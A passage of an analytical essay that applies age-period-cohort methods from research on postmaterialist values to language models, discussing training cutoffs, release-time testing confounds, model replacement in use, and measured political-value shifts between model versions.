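| 1926–1935 | −28 (18%) | −42 (14%) | −31 (13%) |
| 1936–1945 | −19 (18%) | −35 (16%) | −13 (14%) |
| 1946–1954 | 4 (18%) | −27 (17%) | −12 (14%) |
| 1955–1964 | | −19 (20%) | −8 (17%) |
| 1965–1974 | | −25 (3%) | −5 (20%) |
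| 1975 onward | | | 1 (15%) |
| Everyone | −27.6 | −35.5 | −12.3 |

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, whom Fosse lists among those who took up Ryder's approach to cohorts, published a simple way to split such a change in 1989. The researcher fits a regression with only two explanatory variables:

score = constant + b₁ × survey year + b₂ × birth year

Here b₁ is the yearly change within cohorts, and b₂ is the difference in the same survey between people born one year apart. The next step is to average the equation over everyone in the last survey, do the same for the first survey, and subtract. The constant cancels, which leaves

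total change = b₁ × years elapsed + b₂ × change in mean birth year

The first term is the change that the original members would have produced by themselves. The second is the contribution of replacement.

Between 1970 and 1999 the index rose by 15.3 points. Taking the middle birth year of each group, the mean birth year moved from about 1925.5 to 1953.9, or 28.4 years. A regression on the two surveys, weighted equally, gives b₁ = −0.224 and b₂ = 0.767:

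(−0.224 × 29) + (0.767 × 28.4) ≈ −6.5 + 21.8 = 15.3

On these figures, replacement did more than the whole job, since it also had to make up for cohorts that became slightly more materialist. But the same calculation from 1981 to 1999 gives

(0.736 × 18) + (0.589 × 16.9) ≈ 13.2 + 10.0 = 23.2

When the comparison starts in 1981 instead of 1970, more than half of the rise comes from change within cohorts, even though the countries, the question and the final survey are the same. In 1981 Western Europe was in an economic crisis with high inflation, and every cohort was unusually materialist. Inglehart would call much of the later rise a recovery to normal. That is reasonable, but it assumes that 1970 was normal and 1981 was the exception. The choice of survey may matter too. The cohort born in 1946–1954 fell from 4 to −12 in the Eurobarometer data, but Inglehart, using a different survey programme,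 puts the post-war cohorts at about 5 in 2006.

Firebaugh's split is arithmetically correct, but b₂ measures the difference between generations only if ageing has no steady effect. In the additive model, b₁ is the age slope plus the period slope, and b₂ is the cohort slope minus the age slope. If people become half a point more materialist with each year of age, the 1970–1999 figures imply a cohort difference of only 0.27 points per birth year. They also imply that events moved everyone toward postmaterialism by 0.28 points a year, which hid about half of the effect of ageing.

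The political scientist Phillips Shively made this objection in 1991, when he called belief in generational effects as much a matter of faith as belief in ageing effects. Abramson and Inglehart accepted the logic but replied that the two explanations were not equally plausible, because a defender of ageing would have to name the forces that had kept materialism from emerging for decades. That demand is fair, but their own theory partly meets it, since under the scarcity hypothesis growing prosperity should push people of every age toward postmaterialism.

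Tormos concludes that change within cohorts accounted for 63% to 76% of the growth in postmaterialism. An imaginary population without generational replacement shows no trend from 1970 to 1984, the period that Abramson and Inglehart first studied, but it does show one over the longer period. Straight lines fitted to all the surveys rise by 26.8 points for the real population and by 16.9 to 20.5 points for several versions of the imaginary one.

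Those percentages look too high. The fitted line for the real population rises by 26.8 points, but the index rose by only 15.3. Weighting the cohorts' 1999 scores by their 1970 shares of the sample gives an average of −23.6, so change within cohorts accounts for about 4 of the 15 points, or a quarter. Even that estimate depends on the two oldest cohorts, who made up 32% of the sample in 1970 but about 1% in 1999. Abramson and Inglehart hold such cohorts at their earlier scores, partly because postmaterialists tend to be better off and live longer. Doing the same here turns the 4-point rise into a 4-point fall. Tormos's versions with the highest percentages drop cohorts once they become small, which removes the most materialist people from a population that is supposed to have no deaths.

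Still, Tormos is right about the period after 1981. Every cohort in the table became more postmaterialist between 1981 and 1999. Those born in 1936–1945 moved by 22 points, far more than we would expect under the theory, in which adult values are largely fixed.

### Following the same people

Repeated surveys question new people each time, so a cohort's average can stay flat while its members change in opposite directions. Panel studies can detect this because they interview the same people again. Jan van Deth interviewed 569 Dutch people in 1974 and 1979, and found that most of those who were materialists or postmaterialists in the first round were mixed in the second. After adding a third round in 1985, he concluded that much of this movement had been noise and that the underlying dimension was remarkably stable, which fits a theory of lasting values.

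Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a general test on the same idea. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement at 2 in the first round of a survey and 4 in the second. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for the third round is 4, because her latest answer reflects her current view. If she has a settled view and both answers varied around it, the older answer is just as informative as the newer one, and the best guess is nearer 3. It is therefore a sign of lasting change if the second answer predicts the third better than the first answer does.

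They applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study whose panel members were interviewed three times over four years. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than active updating. Most of the change in answers was temporary or came from measurement error. A later version of the test, covering more than 500 questions, supported settled dispositions more strongly. Vaisey and Omar Lizardo had already argued in 2016, from repeated samples of the American public, that dispositions acquired early explain cultural change better than continual adjustment.

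This evidence contradicts Tormos less than it seems to. The within-cohort drift after 1981 was about 0.7 points a year on a scale 200 points wide. That adds up to 13 points over eighteen years but only about 3 over a four-year panel, which would be hard to see among answers as unstable as van Deth's. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the conflicting conclusions in recent work to confusion between whether people change and how much they change, and proposes measuring what proportion of the systematic differences in panel data comes from change over time.

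The balance between generational replacement and people changing their views also depends on the subject. The lasting change that Kiley and Vaisey did find was more common among younger people, and for public behaviour and high-profile issues rather than private attitudes. Tormos (2020), in *The Rhythm of Modernization*, describes baby boomers who were churchgoing and morally conservative when young but later left the church and became more tolerant. Across many countries, he finds that such values changed faster than replacement alone would allow.

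Japanese surveys contain an early example of older adults changing more than younger ones. In 1973 the political scientist Nobutaka Ike looked at how many people were willing to leave everything to political leaders. Between 1953 and 1968, agreement fell from 52% to 39% among those born around 1901, and from 30% to 26% among those born around 1931. The cohorts already differed in 1953, as Inglehart's theory would predict, but the older people closed part of the gap while in their fifties and sixties.

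### Did the question measure values or inflation?

One of the two materialist answers on the four-goal list is about rising prices, and Abramson and Inglehart knew that scores followed the inflation rate. In their 1992 paper, the correlation between inflation and materialism ranged from 0.63 in Britain to 0.87 in the Netherlands, except in Belgium, where it was 0.33. They treated the effect of inflation as a short-term disturbance on top of a generational trend.

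Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, thought the lack of an answer about jobs in the survey could explain much of the trend away from materialism. As inflation fell and unemployment rose across Western Europe in the early 1980s, people who had worried about prices began to worry about jobs. They had to pick something else from the list, and anyone who does not pick prices cannot count as a materialist. The number of materialists would then fall even if people were just as anxious about money as before.

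To test this, the researchers ran an experiment in Canada in 1996, when inflation was 1.6% and unemployment 9.7%. A random half of the respondents received the standard list, and the other half received a list with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". Only 15% chose prices as the most important goal, but 52% chose jobs. Similar experiments in Germany gave similar results. The table shows the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists:

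| | List with prices | List with jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | −8 | −27 |
| Western Germany, 1996 | −14 | −35 |
| Eastern Germany, 1996 | −24 | −51 |
| Western Germany, 1997 | −9 | −37 |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | −22 | −50 |

In 1997 the German interviewers gave both lists to the same people, about fifteen minutes apart. Of the western Germans who counted as postmaterialists on the prices list, 69% did not on the jobs list that followed. Upbringing can't explain the change, because the same people answered both lists.

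Changing one answer option therefore moved the index by 19 to 28 points, more than the whole rise from 1970 to 1999. This shows that the measured level of postmaterialism depends heavily on which options are listed, but not that the trend is false. Testing the trend would have required using the jobs list in 1981 as well, when fewer people might have chosen jobs.

Inglehart and Abramson (1999), in *Measuring Postmaterialism*, accepted that inflation influences the scores, but reported that a substantial shift toward postmaterialism remains after controlling for it. They added that rising unemployment had partly offset the effect of falling inflation, the reverse of what Clarke and colleagues claimed. They also compared eastern Germany with the west, where unemployment was about half as high. If unemployment falsely raised postmaterialism scores, the east should have had a larger share of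 postmaterialists, but it had a smaller one (9% against 16%). This is weak evidence, because the two regions differed in many other ways, including how secure people had felt when young.

The disagreement about unemployment is over whether the regression should include a steady time trend. With the trend included, unemployment no longer seems to increase postmaterialism. Abramson and Inglehart include it to represent generational replacement. Clarke and colleagues answer that any steady trend would also pick up the swing from inflation to unemployment in the 1980s, and that the series is too short to separate the two effects. The critics have the better case on that narrow point, because a linear trend does not show what caused it.

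But the criticism applies more strongly to change within cohorts than to the gaps between them. In any given survey, people of all ages face the same inflation rate and choose from the same four goals, so the lack of an option about jobs should mostly shift their answers in the same way. Clarke and colleagues' own German results support this. After controlling for the version of the list, economic worries, education and income, people aged 18 to 25 had about fifteen times the odds of the oldest group of being postmaterialist rather than materialist. In Canada, however, the same kind of analysis found no clear age difference. An artefact of the question would be most likely to appear in the post-1981 rise within cohorts, which is Tormos's best evidence.

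The format of the question can also affect the gaps. When Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis had Australians rate each goal separately instead of choosing among them, people who rated materialist goals highly tended to rate postmaterialist goals highly too, and age no longer predicted postmaterialism. Inglehart replied that most people approve of all the goals and hurry through ratings, so only a forced choice reveals their priorities. His point about hurried answers is reasonable, but the results still suggest that his generation gap is in which goals people put first, and that young and old may differ much less in which goals they value at all.

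### Values across countries

Inglehart also expected the theory to hold outside Western Europe, and he could check this with the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981. In figures he published in 2008, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while postmaterialists led by 2 to 1 in the United States and 5 to 1 in Sweden. If security drives these differences, poorer countries should become more postmaterialist once a generation has grown up in comfort.

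National values moved apart between 1981 and 2022, according to an analysis by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. The publisher's summary, *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, reports that high-income Western countries became increasingly distinct from the rest of the world, while countries within the same region became more alike. According to *World Value Drift*, a blog post about the study, the questions on which countries diverged most include whether homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable and how important obedience is in children.

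Inglehart's theory is compatible with countries' values diverging for a while, because rich countries had a head start and generational replacement is slow. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar incomes per head held similar values throughout the period. Convergence within regions is harder to explain by security alone, since neighbours can differ widely in wealth, and it suggests that countries also influence one another. But national averages cannot show whether values are changing among young people or across whole populations, so this work does not establish how much of the change comes from replacement.

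*Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) compared surveys from 1990 to 2014 and found that the old Iron Curtain no longer marks a cultural boundary in Europe. Former communist countries that joined the European Union moved toward Western Europe's emphasis on personal freedom and equal opportunity, while a gap opened and widened between the Union and its eastern neighbours. Both groups had emerged from communism within a few years of each other, and their populations had grown up under broadly similar systems.

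## How does the problem carry over to language models?

Language models have no birthdays, but each has a data cutoff, and a researcher who wants to borrow the survey model can treat that cutoff as a birth year. The date of the test then replaces the survey year, and the time since the cutoff replaces age. The three are tied together exactly as they are for people:

test date = cutoff + time since cutoff

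According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, for example, that model's training data ends in January 2026. It was therefore about five months "old" at its release in June, and is about eleven months old in December. The full set of counterparts looks like this:

| In a survey | For a language model | Effect on a value score |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Data cutoff | Training-date effect |
| Survey year | Date of the test | Prompt-era effect |
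| Age | Time since the cutoff | None, if the weights and the test stay the same |
| No counterpart | Build | Generation effect |

Even the first row's comparison, between birth year and training cutoff, is loose, because a birth year marks the start of a person's experience and a cutoff marks the end of a model's training data. Someone born in 1980 did not live through the 1970s, but a model with a later cutoff is usually trained on much of the same text as its predecessor, plus some newer text. A few extra months of data may therefore make little difference to a model's values.

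Still, the cutoff has a detectable effect. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used models' choice of verb tense to infer which year they treat as the present. Across 13 models, the inferred year differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years.

The birth year can also be uncertain, because a model's knowledge may stop being reliable months before its cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025. That is five months before its cutoff, the same as the interval between the cutoffs of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

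### Frozen weights do not age

People change between birth and the day of the interview, whereas a snapshot's weights don't change after release. Developers could keep training a released model on new text, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that this is often impractical and can damage what the model learned earlier. Major updates to existing models are therefore rare.

If the same weights receive the same text under the same settings in 2026 and in 2030, each possible answer has the same probability both times, so the age slope on a fixed test is zero. Time can affect the result only through changes to the model's input or the system around it, such as a new date in the system prompt, a different search result or a reworded question.

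This is a large advantage over surveys. For frozen weights, the assumption Inglehart had to make about ageing follows from how the program works. Knowing one slope is enough to determine the other two.

Researchers can also ask an old version of a model a new question, provided that the version is still available. Clarke and colleagues could not go back to 1981 and offer Europeans a list of goals that included jobs.

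Developers can choose a model's equivalent of a birth year by choosing the dates of its training text. Sociologists have no equivalent method, since they cannot raise the same person in two different centuries. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses ChronoGPT, a family of 26 models of the same size, with one training cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes another family, in which the developers train the same design from scratch for each cutoff on papers, patents and web text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a more extreme case, TimeCapsuleLLM, which trains models only on London English from 1800 to 1875.

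These families are imperfect experiments. ChronoGPT's developers fine-tuned every model on the same examples, limited to the period before 1999. This keeps the post-training constant, but *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests that it probably weakened the influence of each model's own period. A training-date effect measured this way could be smaller than the one in commercial models, whose developers also update the post-training data.

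### When something like ageing returns

Time since the training cutoff matters when a question is about something that can change. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether the current government is too strict on immigration. A model with no access to news will answer about the government described in its training data. If an election then brings in a new government, the same question refers to that one, and the model's answer becomes out of date even though its weights haven't changed.

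The size of such an effect depends on the model. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared models' answers with the outdated answers in old question sets and with current answers from a web search. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relied more on the outdated answers than GPT-4o mini did, and larger models in the Qwen family matched the current answers more often than smaller ones. The standard additive model would not capture this difference, because it assumes that a given age has the same effect on everyone.

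The wording of the questions can also affect whether a model seems to age. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions from scientific papers published over 26 months, and found that eight leading models did no worse on questions about papers from after their cutoffs. Other question sets had shown a clear decline, but it disappeared when a language model rephrased the questions without changing the solutions. These were tests of knowledge and skill, and the results may be different for questions about values. But they suggest that researchers shouldn't treat an apparent ageing effect as a fixed property of a model.

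Where an age-like effect does exist, the identification problem returns with it, even in a very thorough experiment. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year's web text and tested every model on every year. They measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself:

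excess loss(s, t) = loss of model s on year t − loss of model t on year t

Excess loss grew with the gap between the year of the training text, s, and the year of the test text, t. It grew in both directions, but faster when the test text was newer. Thomas and colleagues conclude that predicting the future from the past is harder than the reverse.

The first finding is secure, because a curve that rises on both sides of zero must bend, and the data determine bends. The second is less secure, because the subtraction removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict but not differences in how good each year's text is to train on. Suppose that each year of gap adds 2 points to the loss in either direction, and that each later year of training text lowers the loss on every test by half a point. A model tested on text from three years after its own then has an excess loss of 6 + 1.5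 = 7.5, while a model tested on text from three years before has 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. Future text therefore looks harder to predict than past text, even though the gap itself adds the same amount in both directions.

Thomas and colleagues have some evidence against this alternative. The automatic quality scores of two of their three text collections hardly changed over the years, but the documents did become longer and easier to compress. More models and more test years would not settle the question, because the year of the test text always equals the year of the training text plus the gap. Grouping the years into intervals of unequal width, which Luo and Hodges reject as a remedy for surveys, would not settle it either.

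### Agents with a real age

An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to act over time, and it can have a history even if the model inside it is frozen. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which human owners set up with instructions and source material. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied about 30,000 regularly active agents there between January and June 2026. They examined whether the agents' posts became more repetitive and more alike, so the study concerns variety rather than values.

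An agent's tenure is the number of weeks since its first post. In that time it may have exchanged comments with other agents, and its owner may have revised its instructions or replaced its model. About 94% of the 53 owners in a survey had changed their agent's set-up. An agent can therefore count as "the same agent" without having "the same weights", and in this respect it is more like a person than a model snapshot is.

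Lai and colleagues recognised that they had the age-period-cohort problem, since tenure is the calendar week minus the starting week. With a separate term for every agent and every week, they could not estimate a steady effect of tenure. They therefore made two simpler comparisons, one following the same agents over time and the other comparing agents of different tenure in the same week. The table gives the change per week of tenure, in thousandths, for agents in their first four weeks. On the underlying scale, identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89.

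| Measure | Same agent over time | Different agents in the same week |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of an agent's own posts | −13.0 | −10.0 |
| Distance from other agents' posts | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| Distance from human posts on Reddit | +0.9 | −0.4 |

The last two numbers in the right-hand column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lai and colleagues attribute the fall in variety to ageing because both comparisons show a similar fall. They attribute the growing distance from human posts to calendar time because older and newer agents did not differ in this distance in any given week.

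The argument about variety is persuasive but not conclusive. In the survey notation, the first comparison measures a + p (the age slope plus the period slope) and the second measures a − c (the age slope minus the cohort slope). If they are nearly equal, p + c is close to zero, but p and c could still be large and nearly cancel. The two figures would be exactly the same if ageing had no effect, every passing week lowered all agents' variety by 13, and each week's newcomers were more varied than the last week's by 10. That would be a strange coincidence, so ageing is a much better explanation, but we are ruling out the alternative on plausibility, as Inglehart did.

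A sudden change is easier to date. After 8 April, all the agents became more varied at once, whatever their tenure. But the weekly data collection stopped at the same time. A later collection recovered only the posts that were still online, about 59% of the total, so the jump may be due to which posts survived.

### The confounding that researchers create

Most studies of models' values have a different problem, which comes from the habit of *release-time testing*. A researcher tests each version once, near its release, with the prompts and grader in use at the time, so the test changes from one version to the next.

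Suppose a team does this for three years with a made-up value score:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used | First year's | Second year's | Third year's |
| Score | 40 | 46 | 52 |

The obvious reading is that each new version adds 6 points. But the versions could be identical in their values while each new set of prompts adds 6 points. Or each version could add 2 points and each prompt set 4:

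| Points per new version | Points per new prompt set | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0 | 40, 46, 52 |
| 0 | +6 | 40, 46, 52 |
| +2 | +4 | 40, 46, 52 |
| +10 | −4 | 40, 46, 52 |

If v is the change per version and q the change per prompt set, the score of version n is

40 + (n − 1) × (v + q)

so the scores reveal only that v + q is 6. Testing a fourth version at its release would not help, because every row of the table predicts 58. The rows have very different implications, however. In the first, the developer has moved the model's values by 12 points. In the second, all the movement is in the researcher's own materials, and in the last, the new prompts have hidden part of a larger change in the model.

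Testing models only at release provides less information than an ordinary repeated survey. A repeated survey interviews people of many ages each time, so it can measure trends both within and between cohorts. Release-time testing is like a survey that interviews only 20-year-olds, so it never measures the same cohort twice or two cohorts in the same year.

This link between version and test is avoidable, though. It exists only because nobody gave the old versions the new prompts or the new versions the old ones, and a crossed design does both. No experiment can remove the exact identity, because a model's cutoff date plus the time since cutoff equals the test date by definition. But the identity matters little here, since a frozen model on a fixed test has no age effect to estimate.

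Researchers can avoid this confounding only while they still have access to the models they want to compare. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year to the day after the date in its model ID, and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models limits comparative research. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again, but until then outsiders can't run new tests on retired models.

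An old test can also fail to run on a new version. GPT-6 Astra and the latest version of Anthropic's API, dated October 2026, both reject any request that sets the temperature.

Published results from other teams don't easily fill the gap. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that studies using language models in place of survey respondents usually report one version per model. Comparing two such studies, each with its own prompts, has the same problem as release-time testing, because the model version and the prompts change together.

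### One version, one cutoff

Even a researcher who gave every test to every version would meet a third difficulty. Each version has only one cutoff, so an effect of the cutoff looks just like an effect of the version. In symbols, for version i and test j:

score = constant + version(i) + test(j) + m × cutoff(i)

Here m is the effect of each extra month of training data. Raising m by any amount and lowering the version terms to compensate leaves all the predicted scores the same. If a newer version scores 3 points higher on every test and its cutoff is five months later, the newer training data may explain all 3 points or none of them. It may also have added 5 points while new post-training took 2 away. Adding tests doesn't help separate the two effects, because the cutoff never varies within a version.

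Each model version has only one training cutoff, just as each person has only one birth year. With people, researchers can survey thousands born in each year, so that individual differences average out. Some model versions also share a cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. But averaging these five would not isolate the effect of the cutoff, because they come from one company within a few months and probably share many of its latest methods. Developers tend to introduce new methods and newer data together, so differences in how models are built don't average out as people's differences do.

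The survey model treats birth cohorts as separate groups and has no term for descent, but a developer may train a new version of a language model on the outputs of an old one. The two versions could then express similar positions because the new one inherited them, even if their training data came from very different periods.

Outsiders have little information about what weights, methods or training examples two versions of a model have in common. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes a "line" label that its API attaches to each model, but this identifies only the product line. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, both carry the label "opus". To separate the effects of the cutoff and the build, somebody has to train models that differ in only one of them, as the developers of ChronoGPT and SciTBERT tried to do.

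### Replacement among the models in use

The idea of cohort replacement carries over almost intact from the survey literature. The average values that users encounter can change because people move to newer versions of a model, just as a country's average can change when new cohorts replace old ones. Suppose an old version scores −4 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and a new one scores −2. If the old version's share of conversations falls from 90% to 10%, the average moves from −3.8 to −2.2, although neither version has changed.

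If we use Abramson and Inglehart's method and hold the population's make-up at the original shares, the average stays at −3.8, so replacement accounts for the entire shift of 1.6 points. The corresponding figure for Europeans' values was open to dispute because adults might also have changed their minds, but for frozen versions on a fixed test it has to be 100%. That figure does not explain why the new version scores higher than the old one, which could still be due to its build, its data or both.

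Models are also replaced much faster than people. About 40% of the adults in Inglehart's six countries were replaced over 22 years. According to OpenAI (2026), by late January the vast majority of ChatGPT usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI has released several newer models since then. In *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, Moon (2026) reported the arrival of GPT-6 in October. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) described the planned retirement of that popular model in November, as GPT-6.2 was replacing it.

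Users do not always choose to switch models. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A user could therefore get one version's answer to a moral question and another's to the follow-up.

A plain average over the versions available for testing can differ greatly from what users encounter. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged, so researchers could still test a model that ChatGPT users could no longer select. Weighting each version by its share of use would be better, but the people who stay with an old version may differ from those who leave. Some of GPT-4o's remaining users valued its warmth and its help with creative ideas, and their conversations may have raised political questions less often than other people's. A withdrawn version can also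 return, unlike a birth cohort that has died out. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before and brought it back after these users complained.

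## What shifts have been measured between successive models?

Researchers who compare versions of a model usually ask every version the same questions, so a change in wording cannot explain the result. But the model's build and the date of its training data still change together in nearly every case. Some of the largest measured shifts are in whether a model answers at all, which is easy to mistake for a change of opinion.

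### Willingness to answer

In an early comparison from 2023, Chen and colleagues put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls to that year's March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% in the March version to 22.1% in the June version. In one example, the March version predicted that the United States would become less important in the world, while the June version replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

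GPT-3.5 still answered almost everything, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June, far more than between two runs of the same snapshot. The 27% includes changes of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the answers shifted in either direction overall.

The prompts were identical, and three months left little time for newer text to change a model's outlook. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4's share of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. Anything the two models had in common, such as more recent web pages, is unlikely to have moved them in opposite directions.

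Post-training is the most likely cause, but OpenAI may not have intended GPT-4 to withhold its opinions. The June version had become worse at following instructions in general. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, mainly because the June version capitalised the first letter. The opinion questions also came with an instruction, to pick the best single option, so the same decline may explain why the June version withheld its opinions.

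Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested models from several developers over a much longer period. They matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as socialism with capitalism, and asked each model to make the case that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong. With five phrasings of every request, this gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model. GPT-5.5 graded whether the two answers in a pair used similar rhetoric (sentiment consistency) and how directly each answer helped (helpfulness consistency). The overall score is the average of the two. These are some of the results, in per cent:

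| Model | Average | Sentiment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.8 | 28.1 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 42.6 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0 | 35.4 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.5 | 48.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4 | 29.8 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| Grok 3 | 54.4 | 30.4 | 78.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5 | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4 | 25.2 | 71.5 |

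Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the score rose by 24 points and then fell by 22, so a test of only those two models would have found a difference of about 2 points and missed both changes. Most of the fall was in helpfulness, which dropped by 36 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, while sentiment consistency dropped by 7. It is easier for a model to treat two sides alike when it gives neither much help, and Claude 3 Opus had both the most even rhetoric and the lowest helpfulness of any released model in the study.

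Phan and colleagues kept the prompts and the grader the same, so the build and the training data both remain possible causes. But data cutoffs normally move forward with each version, and a steady effect of newer text could not by itself make a score rise and then fall. At least part of the reversals must therefore come from the build or from a default setting, such as how long the model reasons.

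In Timoneda's comparison, described earlier, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 also differed in which users they answered. The comparison used 50 scripted conversations for each political identity. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up. After the second follow-up, it took a position with 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate liberals. Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of strong liberals at the opening question, and with 62% of moderate conservatives after the second follow-up.

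The direction of the shift in Grok's opinions on abortion also depends on the user. Grok 4.3 no longer sided with strong liberals, but with moderate conservatives its average score rose from 1.9 to 3.58 out of 10, a move toward legal abortion. It is therefore fair to say that Grok moved right on abortion only when describing its answers to liberal users. Some of these averages come from very few answers, because Grok 3 usually declined.

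Comparing two releases also doesn't show how the models changed between them. On Phan and colleagues' consistency measure, Grok 4.3 scored 6 points below Grok 3, but Grok 4.1 Fast, released between them, scored 13 points above Grok 3. Grok's position on abortion may also have changed direction between releases. We can't tell from the February and July conversations, because Grok 3 is no longer available and there are no recordings of the versions in between.

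### Newer models further right, and further left

The best-known claim of a political shift comes from Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), whose study *“Turning right”?* led to reports that ChatGPT was moving right while remaining in the libertarian left. They put the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test to each model more than 3,000 times. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* reports that two November 2023 snapshots, GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106, were further to the right than earlier versions, which included GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 from June. Part of the shift therefore took place within five months.

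With thousands of repetitions, even a small difference between snapshots will be statistically significant. Repetition reduces the noise from a model's random choice of words, but not the uncertainty from testing only these 62 propositions. A different 62 might have shown a larger shift or none.

Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, reports that Liu and colleagues used default settings and three separate accounts, and concluded that the rightward shift was not directly linked to changes in the training data. That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI does not publish its training data and outsiders cannot check whether it changed. Even if two snapshots had the same cutoff, the company could have changed the mix of older text or the examples used in post-training.

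Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reports that GPT-3.5 moved significantly more than GPT-4, and raises the possibility that the models were adapting to their users, since GPT-3.5 had more users. A model snapshot does not learn from its conversations, so users could have influenced the later version only if OpenAI trained it on their chats or ratings. Testing from three accounts shows whether the score depends on who is asking, but not whether users influenced the later version.

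*Changing Tunes* (2026) tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI weekly for 36 weeks, using 200 questions on 12 political topics. The models mostly stayed neutral, but those from more than one company drifted slightly to the right, more on some topics than on others. The shifts often coincided with new releases. The answers also became more hedged.

Weekly testing is an improvement because a jump in the week of a release is good evidence that the new version caused it. Slow movement between releases would need another explanation, such as changes made under the same model name. Weekly testing still doesn't show whether the new build or the newer data caused a jump. The questions came from real regulatory changes, so a version with a later cutoff might have data on how a regulation turned out and answer differently for that reason. Few people would call such a training-date effect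 a change in the model's values.

The hedging could also make the models appear to move right. If their answers started slightly left of centre, adding qualifications to all of them would pull the average toward the middle, even if the models had not become any friendlier to conservative positions. Separately scoring the answers that take a side, as Timoneda did, would help distinguish hedging from a real shift to the right.

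Other researchers have found newer models further to the left. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a voter's views on 38 statements with the official positions of political parties. They converted each model's agreement with the parties into a hypothetical allocation of seats in the German parliament, and took the average position of those seats as the model's position. All the models were left of centre. Across two pairs of models of similar size, Llama 3 was on average 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2.

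Size made a much larger difference than release date:

| Comparison | Difference in left–right position |
|---|---|
| Models with 7–8 billion parameters and the larger models | 9% against 22% left of centre |
| Statements in German and in English | 3.5 points on average, in either direction |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 3 points |
| One American and one Chinese model | 1.8 points |

Models with 32 billion parameters fell in between, at 14%. The last row is very weak evidence, because one pair of models cannot show that a developer's country has no influence. The Llama comparison is better because it keeps size roughly constant, but it has only two pairs.

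Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a similar shift in moral judgments. He had 21 models from six developers rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. In a scenario testing loyalty, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Most models were harsher than Americans about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. American liberals differ from conservatives in much the same way. At almost every developer, the gap between models and people widened as models became larger and more capable.

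### Why the directions disagree

The studies compare models from different developers, and the shifts between successive models differ from one developer to another. The studies also cover different periods, and the GPT scores in Phan and colleagues' series show how much the measured shift can depend on where the period starts and ends.

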